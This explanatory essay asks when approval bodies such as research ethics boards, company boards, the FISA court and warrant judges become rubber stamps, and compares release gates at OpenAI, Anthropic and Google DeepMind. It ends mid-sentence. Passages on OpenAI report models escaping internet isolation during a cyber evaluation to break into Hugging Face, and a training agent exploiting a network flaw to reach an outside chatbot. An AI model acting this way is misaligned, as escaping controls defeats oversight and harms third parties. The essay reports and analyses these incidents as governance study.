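# When oversight bodies become rubber stamps, with lessons for AI approval gates

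## Approval bodies and what it means to become a rubber stamp

Medical researchers need a committee's consent before they try a drug on patients, a developer needs a permit before filling in a wetland, and a chief executive needs the board's vote before buying another company. Each of these is an approval gate, a point at which an activity may not proceed until a named person or body other than the applicant has agreed. The applicant is the person, team or company that asks for approval.

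Approval bodies exist to refuse what should not go ahead, but many of them approve nearly everything. Critics call them rubber stamps, after the inked stamp an office can use to sign papers nobody has read. The criticism is sometimes fair. It can also apply to the approval gates that companies building artificial intelligence (AI) now run to decide whether a new model may go into use.

### Five kinds of approval body

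An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that must approve research on human subjects before it starts. The US Code of Federal Regulations requires at least five members of varying backgrounds, including one scientist and one person whose main concerns lie outside science, and bars members from reviewing projects in which they have a conflict of interest. Congress made IRBs compulsory for federally funded research in 1974, two years after the press exposed the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers withheld treatment from patients with syphilis for decades. Some institutions already had such committees. The National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations* summarises a 1969 survey of 300 biomedical boards, 70 percent of which were older than the Public Health Service's 1966 requirements.

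A corporate board approves a company's largest decisions, such as merging with another company or issuing new shares. Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many large American companies, directors manage the business or direct those who do, and shareholders elect the directors and can usually vote them out. Boards exist because thousands of shareholders cannot run a company themselves and need someone to watch the managers.

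A board's audit committee oversees the company's financial reporting and outside auditor. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had encouraged companies to form audit committees of independent directors since 1940, but Congress did not order binding standards until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after a run of corporate scandals. The SEC's *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* (2003) made the committee, rather than managers, responsible for choosing and paying the auditor, and barred committee members from taking consulting or advisory fees from the company.

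Officials in government permit offices give permission for things the law otherwise forbids, because some activities are worth allowing only on the right terms, which somebody has to work out. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) distinguishes general permits, under which a whole class of activity is "permitted until prohibited", from specific permits, under which each project is "prohibited until permitted". Only specific permits are approval gates, and Biber and Ruhl recommend them where the risk of harm is high and cases differ a good deal.

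The newest of the five is the release gate, which an AI model must pass before staff, customers or the public may use it. The gate exists because many accidents and misuses become possible only once a model is in use. The reviewers may be the company's own employees, outside advisers or both. DeepMind's internal review committee, for example, had a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structure of proteins. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) proposes that an ethics board could serve as a sort of IRB for new models, with a remit wider than protecting research subjects.

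### What makes a body a rubber stamp

A rubber stamp is a reviewing body whose decision would be the same whether or not the proposal was sound. To test whether a body is a rubber stamp, we can ask whether it would still have approved a proposal it passed if that proposal had contained a serious flaw.

Two numbers make this more exact. One is the detection rate, the share of unsound proposals that the reviewer stops or has corrected. The other is the share of sound proposals that the same reviewer holds up. In a working review the detection rate is clearly the higher of the two. In a rubber stamp they are equal, and usually both are close to zero. (A committee that refused three proposals in ten by lottery would fail the test too, though nobody would call it lenient.)

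The definition of a rubber stamp does not include the approval rate, the share of proposals a body approves. If two proposals in a hundred are unsound, a perfect reviewer approves 98 and a rubber stamp approves all 100. An outsider would have trouble telling them apart from those totals.

A body can also review one question properly while rubber-stamping another. In 1982 Goldman and Katz sent the same three flawed research plans to university IRBs. According to the National Academies summary, the 22 boards that took part objected fairly consistently to the consent forms, but a substantial number approved the flawed study designs. The chair of one board replied that judging the design was not an IRB's job.

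Some bodies look like rubber stamps because their applicants prepare well. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rules in secret on government requests to watch suspected foreign agents, and press reports often cited its approval rate of more than 99 percent. Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, explained to the Senate that this figure covers only final applications. Government lawyers normally submit a draft a week ahead. The court's attorneys question it, a judge indicates what won't be approved, and the government then amends the application or drops it. Over three months in 2013, the court's questions led to substantive changes in 24.4 percent of matters. The court produced this count itself, and Walton conceded that deciding which changes were substantial could be a judgement call. The count is decent evidence that somebody was reading the applications, but it doesn't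 show whether the changes were made to the applications that most needed them, which is the test under the definition.

An advisory body differs from a rubber stamp. Its opinion may depend closely on the merits, but nobody has to follow it. Axon, the maker of the Taser, had an outside ethics board of eleven members, and nine of them resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them first. Those members evidently had a view of the merits, but they had no power to block the plan. In a 2023 survey of the field, Schuett and colleagues found only one company ethics board that could make binding decisions, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what may stay up on Facebook and Instagram.

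Capture occurs when a reviewer comes to serve the applicants it ought to check. A captured body may well fail the same test as a rubber stamp, since it approves those applicants' proposals whether or not they are sound. More time and better information will help reviewers who miss flaws, but not the members of a captured body, who see the flaws and approve anyway.

A regulator can look captured when it isn't, though. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) models an honest regulator that knows less about a product than the firm that made it. The firm can run experiments, which cost it money and have public results, and may then submit the product, keep testing or give up. When experiments are expensive, a firm with a poor product is tempted to skip them, so the regulator distrusts quick submissions and rejects more of them. Cheap experiments give the regulator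 less reason for suspicion, and more bad products get through. Firms with cheap experiments tend to be the largest and oldest, so the regulator appears to favour big companies even though the model includes no favouritism. After long development the pattern reverses, and smaller firms' bad products are approved more often. Carpenter and Ting found support for these predictions in US drug approvals, although their data are observational.

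### How a gate reduces harm

Rules often make refusal the most laborious option for an approval body, even though it is the obvious one. Under the Department of Health and Human Services' *IRB review of research* (2020), a board that turns a study down must give its reasons in writing and let the researcher respond. Many low-risk studies go through expedited review, in which the chair or one or more experienced members review the study instead of the full board. These reviewers can approve a study or require changes, but only the full board can disapprove it. The rule protects researchers from one person's whim, but it also means that rejecting a study takes a full board meeting even when a single reviewer could have approved it.

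Reviewers ask for changes more often than they reject a proposal. An office that issues specific permits negotiates terms with the applicant, and boards of directors can push back even more quietly. In *What Do Boards Really Do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach read the board minutes of eleven companies in which the Israeli government holds a large stake. Directors voted against the chief executive's position only 3.3 percent of the time, but in 63 percent of meetings they voted against it at least once, asked for more information or took an initiative of their own.

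Approval bodies can require changes that leave the flaw in place and so do not reduce harm. A 1970s study, also summarised by the National Academies, found that IRBs changed or queried half of the projects they reviewed, most often over consent. On average, the revised consent forms were not significantly more readable or complete than the originals.

The remaining route is deterrence, which is hard to measure because it works on proposals the reviewer never sees. American merger law provided something close to an experiment. Firms planning a merger above a certain size must notify the antitrust authorities and wait before closing the deal. In 2001 an amendment sharply raised the size threshold, and notifications fell by 70 percent. The law on which mergers were legal did not change. Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, found that among the newly exempt deals, investigations fell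 almost to zero while mergers between competitors rose sharply. Larger deals, which still required notification, showed no such rise. Evidently firms had been holding back mergers they expected the authorities to block. Wollmann (2023), in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, judged the lost deterrence to be orders of magnitude more important than the lost enforcement.

Surveys collected in the UK government's *The deterrent effect of competition authorities' work* (2017) also suggest that merger control leads firms to abandon 4 to 18 percent of potential mergers and to restructure another 2 to 15 percent. An authority with few cases may therefore be bad at finding offenders, or so good at deterring them that few remain.

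An approval body deters weak proposals when applicants expect it to refuse them. Once they learn that it approves everything, they have no reason to hold weak proposals back, so the proposals it receives may get worse. Even a vigilant body cannot deter every weak proposal. In Carpenter and Ting's model, the regulator can discourage firms from submitting the worst products but cannot screen out those just below the standard, because from outside they look too much like those just above it.

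A rubber stamp still deters some applicants through the cost of applying. Biber and Ruhl describe paperwork, legal fees and administrative charges as barriers to entry that weigh most heavily on small applicants. These costs reduce the number of proposals by screening out applicants who can't afford them, whether or not their plans are sound.

### Two errors

An approval gate can err by approving something unsound or by blocking something sound. Carpenter and Ting give examples of both from US drug regulation. Regulators approved the painkiller Vioxx, and an epidemiologist at the Food and Drug Administration later estimated that it caused 27,000 to 55,000 deaths between 1999 and 2003. A delay also blocks a sound drug for as long as it lasts. One critic estimated that the late arrival of the heart drug alprenolol caused more than 10,000 American deaths a year, though Carpenter and Ting point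 out that no rigorous statistics supported this figure. Scholars make a similar complaint about IRBs. *Victims in Our Own Minds* recounts a presidential address in which a scholar named Feeley argued, to cheers, that the boards constrain even low-risk research and leave investigators little recourse.

Approving fewer unsound proposals tends to mean rejecting more sound ones, because reviewers work from imperfect evidence and some sound proposals look worse on paper than some unsound ones. A reviewer who demands stronger evidence will reject more of both kinds, and one who accepts weaker evidence will approve more of both.

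Adding reviewers does not remove the trade-off between approving unsound proposals and blocking sound ones. Suppose that each of two reviewers wrongly approves 20 percent of unsound proposals and wrongly blocks 10 percent of sound ones, and that their mistakes are independent. If both must approve, only 4 percent of unsound proposals get through (0.2 × 0.2), but the pair blocks 19 percent of sound ones (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). If one approval is enough, the pair blocks only 1 percent of sound proposals (0.1 × 0.1) but lets through 36 percent of unsound ones (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). These figures depend on the mistakes being independent. Two reviewers who read the same summary from the same applicant are likely to miss the same flaw, in which case the second approval adds little.

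An approval body can reduce both errors at once, approving unsound applications and refusing sound ones, only if its reviewers get better at telling the two apart. That takes time, expertise, and information that the applicant did not select. A body that has lost all three can only choose which error to make. It will generally approve, because refusing everything would halt the activity it oversees.

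Six conditions push an approval body toward becoming a rubber stamp. Reviewers with too many proposals for the time they have cannot read any of them closely enough to find the rare bad one. Reviewers who know only what the applicant tells them will not learn what the applicant missed or left out. If the applicant also appoints them, pays them or can remove them, they may lose their place by refusing. Legal liability for a decision can make reviewers more careful, or only more careful to leave a good record. When a review comes late, people have already spent the project's money and announced its date. Finally, completing the documents can replace judging the risk. This is a particular hazard for IRBs because, as *Regulating Human Research* describes, they manage compliance with federal regulations as well as making ethical decisions.

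## How an AI model is approved for use and release

Whether any of these six conditions arises at a release gate depends on who prepares the evidence, who makes the recommendation, who decides, who can reverse the decision, and what happens if one of them does nothing. Neither the United States nor the European Union licenses AI models before release, so the companies that build them have written most of the approval procedure.

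*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reports that developers' policies share an intention to set up internal and external oversight. But who has the authority to make decisions differs considerably between OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini).

### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk of severe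 harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development as well.

The first step is to decide whether the framework applies. It covers every frontier model (one of the company's most advanced) that OpenAI plans to release. It also covers significant new agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks on their own, even if only staff will use them. Big changes to existing models are covered too, such as letting customers retrain them. Smaller models derived from one that fell short of High usually need no additional safety measures. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides doubtful cases. The chief executive or a delegate appoints its members, who are leaders from different parts of OpenAI.

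Staff then run automated tests. For each test, a score is set in advance that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. Staff test a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, because an attacker might find a way around the refusals. OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, since users may later find ways to get more out of it. The SAG receives the results in a Capabilities Report. It can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for a deeper study, for example by outside laboratories.

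The framework doesn't specify which team writes this report. The obvious candidate is OpenAI's preparedness team, but its status is disputed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, writes that the Financial Times reported the team's disbandment in July 2026 and that OpenAI says the team still exists.

For a model that has crossed a threshold, staff also compile a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, matches each to a safeguard, gives evidence of how well the safeguards work, and estimates the risk that remains once they are in place. The SAG can then recommend deployment, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more restricted release. OpenAI does not list a recommendation never to release the model among these options, and it wants the SAG's requests to be "as targeted and non-disruptive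 as possible" while still reducing severe risks.

The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. Leadership can also decide without the SAG, which OpenAI says "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", so a release need not wait if the SAG is late or silent. The SAG is therefore an advisory body. Approval rests with the chief executive, who also runs the company that wants to release the model, which makes it hard to separate the approver from the applicant.

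The board sits above the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports from leadership, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. Neither has to review a release beforehand, so if they do nothing, the chief executive's decision stands. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, which would at least let them see whether leadership had overruled it.

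This procedure mostly covers release, but in July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models got past the controls that cut them off from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), so an approval gate just before public release would not have covered it. No one was monitoring the model either. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

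OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before moving to the next stage, a model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short of the standard, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

The first of these reviews comes before staff can use a research model in their ordinary work. Until then the model runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach. Outside the sandbox, it can access the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure, which OpenAI describes as a large step up in risk. 日本時事新聞 reports that the tests at this stage check for particular failures, such as a model slipping past security restrictions. They also replay records of past work by Codex, OpenAI's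 programming assistant, to see how the new model tends to behave. Other tests measure how easily a monitor could spot misbehaviour. OpenAI also installs the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses for the public.

Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests of a model's behaviour and safety and reviews the alerts that monitors raised while staff were using it. It also attacks its most advanced models with an automated system to see whether the safeguards hold. Outside organisations test the most capable models too. OpenAI publishes the results in a system card, which describes what the model can do and how it performed in safety tests.

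The SAG may check the decisions at each stage, and the Safety and Security Committee, now part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, oversees them. Because the wording is "may", a model can apparently go into staff use without the SAG's involvement. That would be consistent with the 2025 framework, which already let leadership act alone.

OpenAI's system now stops a research job automatically, without waiting for a person to decide, if a monitor detects that the model has reached the internet. It also calls in security staff. The change followed an incident on September 20, 2026, when an agent in training found a flaw in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable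 models until October 1.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues for a further check during training. Companies would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and was still working on a framework for it, so it is not yet an approval gate.

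OpenAI first applied the framework's Critical threshold to a model called Astra. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, and it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. In August 2026 it concluded that Astra might already be Critical for cybersecurity. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, put its largest training run on hold and announced that it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, confirmed the Critical finding and described stronger safeguards for release. The company slowed down, as its rules implied, but it began the rewrite only after a model had apparently reached the threshold, and the new framework may well change who decides what.

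Outside assessors have recently joined the process. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will evaluate the alignment of OpenAI's models (whether they behave as intended), their safeguards and the monitoring systems. Under the 2025 framework, the SAG may ask for independent opinions, which become part of the evidence it considers. An outside expert who finds a serious problem can therefore inform the SAG's recommendation but has no vote on the release.

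### Anthropic

Anthropic assesses risk mainly on a schedule, and many releases come between reports. The main document under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026) is a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. The report covers every model available to the public on a given date, plus any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier reports described.

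Anthropic can deploy a new model before the next Risk Report. If it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis at release. For a model that only staff use, the deadline is 30 days after the company determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks, so staff may have been using it for a month or more before the analysis appears. In the next Risk Report, the company discusses whether these decisions still seem reasonable.

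The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, approves individual models. The RSO's duties include approving "relevant model development or deployment decisions" based on the company's risk assessments. The policy does not define "relevant", but it makes the RSO responsible for judgment calls about how to interpret the policy.

A Risk Report involves more people. Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and write the draft. Colleagues then look for gaps and weak methods, and the company usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. Nobody has the SAG's formal role of making a recommendation, but the chief executive and the RSO receive the comments along with the draft. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment and further development.

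They approve the report before sending it, with their decisions and the internal feedback, to Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which elects directors to the board. The policy does not expressly give either body the power to overturn an ordinary approval. The board hardly needs that power, because directors can direct a company's managers anyway. But the decision takes effect without either body's agreement, and it stands if they do nothing.

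There is an exception for arguments about marginal risk. Anthropic may conclude that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but defend going ahead partly on the ground that other developers' models would pose much of that risk anyway. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve the Risk Report, and it is not approved if either one doesn't respond.

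Anthropic does not specify who decides whether the argument has played a major role. Presumably the chief executive and the RSO decide first, since they receive the report first. The board and LTBT could disagree when they read it, but by then they would be disputing a decision already made. A report that relied on the same argument a little less openly might never need approval from the board and LTBT.

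The exception matters more than it would have under earlier versions of the policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026, reasoning that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might end up less safe.

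Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained before it proceeds, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, and it must at least match their protections. The policy requires no delay when several developers are close together and some of them are careless, which is also when a marginal-risk argument is most tempting. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

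An outside reviewer receives the Risk Report within one week of its going to the board and LTBT, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days of receipt. The comments could therefore be due as late as 37 days after the board and LTBT receive the report. By then, most of the models in it would already be on sale, and the chief executive and RSO would have approved the report weeks earlier. For now, the comments can more easily influence the next decision than the one they address. Anthropic intends to work toward finishing the external review before the board and LTBT begin theirs, and may require this later.

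A full external review is required only if the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated research and the public version omits so much that a reader couldn't judge whether to agree with it. A model would cross that threshold if, for example, it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The RSO, the chief executive, the board and the LTBT can each decide alone that the public version omits too much. Since April 2026, the LTBT can also request an external review on its own initiative, and it approves the choice of reviewers (Anthropic 2026, version history). The LTBT cannot reject a report, but it can use these powers to get a second opinion on one.

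At least 200 Anthropic employees see the unredacted report, and any employee can report a breach of the policy anonymously. An outside firm checks roughly once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. Badly judged approvals would therefore pass this review if they were correctly documented.

### Google DeepMind and the three procedures compared

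Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3, September 2025) defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections. Staff test for early signs that a model is approaching one of these levels. If the model reaches one, they write a safety case, and the company can release the model publicly only after a corporate governance body finds the case adequate. Version 3 extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

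If that body does nothing, the model stays unreleased. On paper this is stricter than the ordinary procedure at OpenAI or Anthropic, but it is also vaguer. The February 2025 version gave three examples of suitable bodies: DeepMind's AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The framework does not specify which of them decides in a given case or who can overrule it. Outsiders cannot tell how independent the reviewers are of the people who want the release.

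| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the evidence | Staff, in a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report | Staff, in a periodic Risk Report and separate analyses of much stronger models | Staff, in a safety case for each critical capability level reached |
| Who recommends | The SAG | Nobody formally; colleagues and usually outsiders comment | No separate adviser named |
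| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and RSO; also the board and LTBT if marginal risk plays a major role | A corporate governance body |
| Who can reverse the decision | The board | The board, through its general authority over managers | Not specified |
| If the reviewers do nothing | Leadership can go ahead without the SAG, and its decision stands unless the board acts | The decision stands, except that marginal-risk cases need explicit approval | A model that has reached a critical level stays unreleased |
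| Outside review | Optional under the 2025 framework | Compulsory in narrow cases or at the LTBT's request | Optional |

OpenAI also takes competitors' actions into account. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic has no exact equivalent to this last condition, but it requires more people to agree. OpenAI's chief executive can make the adjustment without a board vote, so the person with the strongest commercial reason to relax the safeguards also judges whether the conditions hold.

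### What governments can require

Under a US order of June 2, 2026, the federal government can examine a new model for up to 30 days before its release. Participation is voluntary, so the examination delays a release only if the developer agrees to wait.

The federal testing agreements are also voluntary. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. The institute's testers can tell a company about a flaw it has missed, but they can't order the company to fix it.

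California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and to follow it. They must also publish a transparency report on each new frontier model by the day they deploy it, report serious safety incidents to the state, and regularly send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. No state official approves a model before release, so a developer can release it the same day it publishes the required documents, though it may face penalties later if it has broken its own framework.

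OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets this law. It treats a single incident as catastrophic if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a far lower threshold than the thousands of casualties in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. If the residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI commits not to deploy the model without further safeguards. It also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what might make that reasoning fail. The law has made OpenAI publish a standard for release but has not given the decision to anyone new. For details of who decides, the document refers readers back to the Preparedness Framework, which leaves the decision to the chief executive.

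This is perhaps unsurprising, because the companies' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for the California law and the European Union's AI Act, as GovAI points out. Legislators took procedures that companies had designed for themselves and required other companies to have something similar.

The European rules go further. The AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and its Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties in the Act apply either way. Developers who sign must decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and must not go ahead with a model that exceeds it. They must also send a report on each new model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The AI Office does not have to approve the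 report before the release.

A signatory also has to keep the report up to date. OpenAI commits to revising its report if it has reasonable grounds to think its case for accepting the risk no longer holds, for instance after a serious incident or further training that changes what the model can do. It also considers an update every six months for its most capable models, but can skip one if the model's abilities have not materially changed or if a more capable model is less than a month away. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary is the legal provider of its models in Europe. The subsidiary's board oversees the risks for EU purposes, but OpenAI does not give it an express veto over a release.

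Of these public measures, only the AI Act lets an authority take a model off the market against the developer's wishes. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and it can fine one that refuses. This power applies only to the European market, and the Commission is likely to use it after release, because the developer's report may arrive on the day the model goes on sale.

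## Telling a working review from a rubber stamp

OpenAI and Anthropic have published who can refuse to approve a model. It is harder to find out whether those people would refuse a dangerous one, and the same problem arises with research ethics boards, company boards and courts. Critics usually look first at how often a body refuses anything.

### What an approval rate leaves out

Suppose a body receives 1,000 proposals, 20 of them unsound. A careful reviewer catches 18 of the unsound ones (90 percent) and wrongly refuses about 10 of the 980 sound ones (1 percent). That is about 28 refusals, for an approval rate of 97.2 percent. Another reviewer who refuses 28 proposals at random, without reading any, has the same approval rate. But this reviewer stops an average of only 0.56 unsound proposals (20 × 0.028) and so lets through 19 or 20, compared with the careful reviewer's 2.

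An approval rate is more useful if we know from some other source how many proposals are unsound. If 20 of 1,000 proposals are unsound and a body refuses only one proposal, its detection rate is at most 5 percent, unless it gets flaws corrected before approving. Usually, though, nobody knows how many are unsound.

Re-examining a sample of approved proposals may not show an auditor whether a review is working, because only about 2 percent of the random reviewer's approvals are unsound. An auditor who checked 100 of them without making a mistake would still have a 13 percent chance of finding nothing wrong. Checking the refusals is much quicker, because about 18 of the careful reviewer's 28 refusals are right, compared with fewer than one of the random reviewer's. Checking refusals doesn't help with a body that refuses nothing.

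### Reading time and search warrants

If we can't count the flaws that reviewers miss, we can still ask whether they read what they approve. In the United States, police usually need a judge's approval to search a home. An officer swears to a written statement called an affidavit, and the judge decides whether it establishes probable cause, roughly a reasonable basis for believing that the search will turn up evidence of a crime.

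The largest study of these decisions is *Unwarranted Warrants?* (2025), by de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley. It covers 33,465 applications filed in Utah between March 2017 and January 2020 by more than 3,200 officers and reviewed by nearly 120 judges and magistrates. Utah's electronic system records, to the second, when the officer submits an application, when the judge first opens it and when the judge decides. The researchers know of no other state that records the opening time, which is needed to separate reading time from time in the queue.

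Judges approved over 93 percent of the applications at the first attempt and 98 percent eventually. The median review took three minutes, and one in ten took a minute or less. An average adult reads non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, so three minutes is enough for roughly 700 words. Judges probably read legal documents faster, and much of an affidavit is standard wording they have seen many times.

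Even so, review time did not increase in proportion to the length of the documents. After allowing for length and complexity, de Figueiredo and colleagues concluded that judges had skimmed or not finished at least half of the affidavits they approved. The result held when the researchers accounted for innocent explanations that judges had suggested in interviews, such as simple drunk-driving cases, passages repeated within a warrant, and resubmissions of applications they had already read.

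Warrant reviews were already fast before electronic filing. In a study published in 1985, researchers observed 84 warrant proceedings, which lasted a median of two minutes and twelve seconds.

Short reviews limit what judges can catch, since they can't notice flaws in paragraphs they haven't read. But we can't infer from review times how many applications were flawed. Probable cause is a low standard, affidavits are fairly short, and officers may mostly submit good applications, in which case three minutes could be enough.

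de Figueiredo and colleagues also found large differences between judges. In some cases, judges in the same district were 15 or 20 percentage points more likely to approve a warrant than their colleagues, or took seven times as long. Approval rates and review times also varied with a judge's earlier career. The researchers count this variation, along with the few applications that went through several revisions, as evidence that judges don't simply rubber-stamp everything. The revisions do suggest that. The variation between judges is weaker evidence, because judges who refused at random, some more often than others, would differ in the same way.

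The best check would be to see whether the refused applications were worse than the approved ones. The researchers couldn't do this, because Utah's public database contains the text of approved applications only. They read a random sample of those and found warrants that were unconstitutionally vague, relied on uncorroborated evidence or contained important errors that the judge had missed. This is direct evidence of failed reviews, but it doesn't show what share of flawed applications judges catch.

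More time would help with some of these failures but not others. In 2020, police in Louisville, Kentucky, killed Breonna Taylor during a raid on her home. According to press reports that the study cites, the judge who approved the warrant had signed five "no-knock" warrants in twelve minutes. These warrants let officers enter without announcing themselves. A careful reader could have noticed that the affidavit offered little or no evidence to justify a no-knock entry. But officers had also lied in the affidavit, and the judge could not have discovered that by rereading it.

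### Questions in the boardroom

For company boards, the closest equivalent to Utah's time stamps is the minutes of their meetings. The Israeli minutes that Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied recorded everything said, and the two researchers coded 2,459 decisions and updates from 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings. (The working paper's abstract counts eleven companies. A summary by its publisher, the National Bureau of Economic Research, which gives these totals, counts nine.)

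Directors were given only one option on 99 percent of the issues. They could accept it, reject it or ask for something else, but they could hardly ever compare it with an alternative. Supervision of managers accounted for 67 percent of the issues, and directors often had nothing to refuse because they received updates more often than they made decisions. Their 3.3 percent rate of disagreement with the chief executive may therefore make them look more like a rubber stamp than they were.

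Directors did more than agree in 63 percent of meetings. Defenders of boards can cite this figure, but it depends heavily on how many issues a meeting covers. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach report that directors asked for more information on 8 percent of issues and took an initiative on 8.1 percent, so they acted on roughly one issue in six. The average meeting covered about six issues. If these actions were spread randomly across issues, we would expect at least one in about two thirds of meetings.

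One issue in six is still far more than we'd expect from directors who weren't paying attention. But asking for information takes a director very little effort, and the totals don't separate questions about weak proposals from questions about sound ones. The companies are also atypical, because the government appoints their directors, who usually have smaller financial incentives than directors of private companies.

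### Changes made before approval

Directors and judges can improve a proposal without refusing it, and people have argued for years about how much credit the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court deserves for such improvements. By the end of 2012, the court had refused about a dozen of some 34,000 applications. Walton argued that these totals leave out changes made to drafts, which he said occurred in 24.4 percent of matters.

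Later statistics support his way of counting. Since 2015 the Administrative Office of the US Courts has published yearly figures that include changes between a draft and the final application. For 2017 it reported 1,614 applications. The court denied 26 in full and 50 in part, and modified 391. It therefore refused or changed 29 percent of them, which doesn't fit the critics' description of the court as a rubber stamp.

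That same year, however, the court approved three government requests to keep watching Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reported at least 17 significant errors and omissions in the four applications in the case. The department later conceded that the last two lacked a sufficient legal basis.

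Horowitz then looked at whether the Page case was unusual. The FBI is supposed to keep a file of documents supporting every factual statement in an application. In March 2020 he reported on a sample of 29 applications to watch US citizens and residents, from eight FBI field offices. The FBI couldn't find the file for four. In all the other 25, his auditors found apparent errors or statements that the file didn't adequately support, an average of about 20 per application.

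Most of these mistakes may have been harmless. In a 2021 follow-up audit, Horowitz reported that government lawyers had confirmed 209 errors in the 29 applications and considered only four material, so it would be unfair to conclude that the court should have refused all 29. But the court had not found the errors through its questions, because the judges and their staff checked each application against the law and for internal consistency, not against the FBI's files.

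Changes made before approval can therefore justify a near-zero refusal rate, but only for the kinds of flaws they correct. The court could spot a weak legal argument or a gap in the story, but the 24.4 percent and 29 percent figures don't measure how well it caught false statements that read well. Horowitz could find those because he had information from outside the application.

### Seeded tests

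Testers can also submit a proposal with flaws they planted themselves, called a seeded test, to see whether the reviewers catch them.

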